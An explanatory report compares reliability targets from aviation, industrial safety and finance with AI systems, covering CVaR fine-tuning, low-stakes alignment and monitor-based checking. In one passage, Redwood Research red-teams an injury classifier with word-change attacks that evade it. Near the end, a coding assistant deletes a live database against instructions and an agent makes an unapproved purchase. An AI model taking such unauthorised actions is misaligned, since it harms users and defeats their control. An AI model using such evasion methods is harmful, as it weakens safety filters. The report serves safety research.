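| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
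| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the target equally among them, which limited each kind to one per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues describe the result more loosely, as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

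The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also check that failures they treat as independent don't share a cause, such as a design error or a fire that damages two systems.

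Industrial plants use similar limits for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. *SIL Calculations* (The 61508 Association, 2024) lists them by how often a system fails when the plant needs it.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
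| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers usually calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result can depend heavily on their assumptions. In one example, the Association calculates that a shutdown system with three pressure sensors and two valves fails on one demand in 777. When it allows for more shared causes of failure and for annual tests that miss some faults, the result is one in 295. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, does not accept claims of fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours for a system that works continuously.

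A fixed limit protects people who gain nothing from a system, because a company can't justify harming them by pointing to a large profit. But it also ignores the system's benefits. The company in the example would have to reject its upgrade under a limit of 2 failures per 100,000, even if each failure cost only $10, but could accept it under a limit of 10, even if each failure cost $5,000.

Limits as strict as those in aviation would also be impossible to verify by testing a widely used chatbot. Suppose a developer handles a billion queries a day and wants at most ten serious incidents a year, split equally among 100 kinds of failure. Each kind could occur at most once in about 3.7 trillion queries, and showing this would take about 11 trillion tests without a failure. Aircraft makers can calculate very low failure rates from the known rates of individual parts, but nobody can divide a language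 model into such parts. A developer could still apply the rule against single failures by requiring a separate check before an agent does something dangerous.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the benefits but gives more weight to bad results. It is the average of the worst share α of outcomes, where α might be 5% or 0.1%. When α is 100%, it is the ordinary average.

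In the upgrade example, suppose a serious failure costs $500 and an ordinary failure earns nothing. The table shows the average result per task.

| Tasks included | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | $1.895 | $1.915 |
| Worst 5% | −$0.10 | $0.30 |
| Worst 0.1% | −$5 | −$25 |

The new version is better on average and over the worst 5% of tasks, but five times worse over the worst 0.1%. The old version has the better CVaR whenever α is below 4%, so which version ranks higher still depends on which α someone chooses.

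An older measure called value at risk gives only the cut-off for the worst outcomes. For the worst 0.1% of tasks, the cut-off is $0 for both versions, because even the mildest outcome in that group is an ordinary failure. Value at risk therefore doesn't show that serious failures have become five times as common. After the global financial crisis, banking regulators replaced it with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (Bank for International Settlements, 2016). Banks must calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, which means averaging the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

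Researchers have also used CVaR to train language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that when developers limit only a model's average harmfulness, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. They train on CVaR in this form:

CVaR = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − Z, 0)],

where Z is the score of an answer and η is a cut-off that the program learns. Only answers that score below η incur a penalty, and a smaller α makes the penalty larger. For the new version in the table, with η = 0 and α = 0.1%, the average shortfall is $0.025 and CVaR is −0.025/0.001 = −$25.

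Previous methods trained a model for one fixed level of caution, α. Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more caution with medical advice than with creative writing. In tests on small open models, the single model did about as well as separate models trained for each level.

Their method averages the worst answers to each prompt, then averages over all prompts. This targets bad answers that come up by chance. As in ordinary training, a rare prompt still gets very little weight, even if the model fails on it every time.

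CVaR also doesn't remove the measurement problem. In a test of 10,000 tasks, the worst 0.1% is ten results, and all ten could easily be ordinary failures.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, describes when average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When users start sending unfamiliar inputs, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up.

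Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose ρ is $10 and k is 100, and ignore any constant factor. After a million decisions, the bound is $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If one decision could cost $10 million, the second figure would be $100,000 per decision, and the bound would be useless.

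Small failures can also create high stakes under this formula. A $100 mistake is minor, but if a widely used model makes it a million times before anyone retrains the model, the loss is $100 million. Faster detection and retraining reduce k, which can make an application safer even if the model's failure rate stays the same.

Christiano argues that ordinary training should be able to meet this goal if it has a good enough objective, though the mathematical proof doesn't cover neural networks. Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. Even if big changes take thousands of small steps, AI systems could do great harm if people couldn't understand what each step did. For the same reason, retraining won't fix a medical chatbot's errors if neither its users nor its developer notices them.

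Expected value works well in low-stakes settings, where a company can release an upgrade to some users, count the failures and reverse the decision. In the example, using the new version for 300,000 tasks would cause about 12 extra serious failures. Learning the failure rate this way may be acceptable if each failure means a lost parcel, but not if it means a death.

### Redwood's experiment

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a system reliable enough for high-stakes use (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The goal was to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use while keeping good average performance. As a harmless substitute for a catastrophe, the researchers chose a story sentence in which a character is injured.

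One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury and rejected it if the estimate was above about 0.2%. The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the failures they found. Contractors first wrote examples with injuries that the classifier missed, then GPT-3 reworded those examples, and finally the contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier.

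The retraining made attacks slower. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But the retraining had no clear effect on how often the classifier missed injuries in ordinary stories. In a random sample of 100,033 story excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and fully retrained classifiers each missed two of these.

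The strict cut-off therefore accounts for most of the low failure rate. About one in 41 sentences in the sample contained an injury before filtering, compared with about one in 37,000 of those the classifier accepted. But the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. When the researchers used it to filter new stories, it rejected 50% to 60% of the suggested sentences, so the first model had to write two or more for each one the classifier accepted. People rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. Quality may be easier to maintain in fiction, which allows many good next sentences, than in answers to medical questions.

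A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said the project had fallen well short of its goal and its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, a researcher had found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier rated only 0.10% likely to describe an injury. Redwood suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. It also thought better choices might have worked, such as training on more extreme failures and retraining more often. The experiment therefore leaves open whether adversarial training can produce very high reliability.

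Later research has looked for ways to reduce failures that rarely occur in ordinary training. Wu and Hilton's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, explains that if even one failure in use is unacceptable, and a model will receive far more inputs in use than in training, training alone can't make the failure rare enough. This is one reason they want estimates of the failure's probability that a developer can train the model to lower without first finding an example of the failure.

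Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025) trained a second model to produce the main model's bad outputs, so that these kept appearing in training after they had become rare. In a small test with two-word outputs, standard training quickly made offensive words less likely and then almost stopped improving. The new method made them much less likely than that, with nearly the same average score, but each training step took about twice as much computation. The test was simple enough to calculate the exact probability of a bad output, which isn't possible for a normal chatbot.

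### The price of reliability

A company can also make a system more reliable without retraining it, by letting it decline some tasks, having a person check its work, or spending more on computation. The table gives hypothetical costs of these measures for the upgraded system, which has 50 serious failures a month. In this example, each check by a person costs 50 cents and each run of the model costs 5 cents.

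| Measure | Monthly cost | Serious failures prevented | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the riskiest 1% of tasks, which contain half the failures | $20,000 | 25 | $800 |
| Decline 1% of tasks at random | $19,400 | 0.5 | $39,000 |
| Have a person check every task | $500,000 | 45 | $11,000 |
| Have a person check the 1% a monitor flags, which contain 80% of the failures | $5,000 | 36 | $140 |
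| Run the model three times on every task, preventing 60% of failures | $100,000 | 30 | $3,300 |

Declining tasks and checking flagged ones are worthwhile only if the system or a monitor can identify which tasks are risky, but the Princeton researchers found that newer agents weren't consistently better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

The human checks in the table catch 90% of failures, based on HSE's figures for plant operators. Operators typically fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, or one in 100 at best where designers and managers have taken exceptional care. Someone checking thousands of mostly correct AI answers may do worse, especially if the mistakes look convincing. Users also do some of the checking. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking answers, was the most common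 concern about AI.

Extra computation helps with some failures much more than others. Running a model again doesn't fix its answers to inputs it consistently gets wrong. In Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning helped one model much more with symbols than with images.

These measures can also change whether the upgrade is worthwhile. If the company has people check the flagged tasks with either version, and the monitor works equally well on both, the upgrade adds about 11 serious failures a month instead of 40. The break-even cost per serious failure then rises from $1,000 to about $3,600.

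### More capable systems and riskier work

There may be no trade-off if a better model also has fewer serious failures. Accuracy and reliability mostly rose together across Princeton's agents, although that doesn't show what happens to failures as rare as one in 100,000. If the upgrade cut the serious failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000, the company would gain both capability and reliability.

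But a company may give a more reliable system riskier work. Suppose an older system suggests refunds for an employee to approve, and 10 in 100,000 suggestions lead to a $50 loss. A newer system fails half as often but can change customers' accounts itself, so each failure costs $1,000. The expected loss rises from half a cent to five cents per task. The newer system can still be a sensible choice if its extra work is worth more than 4.5 cents per task.

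Rabanser and colleagues list incidents that show how much a system's powers affect the harm it can do. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, but a person had to follow the advice before it did any damage. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval.

A company can limit the harm from rare failures without knowing the failure rate. It can give an agent a copy of a database instead of the original, or have the payment system reject any refund above $50. These limits make some tasks slower or impossible, but they still work when the model fails in a way that no one tested for.
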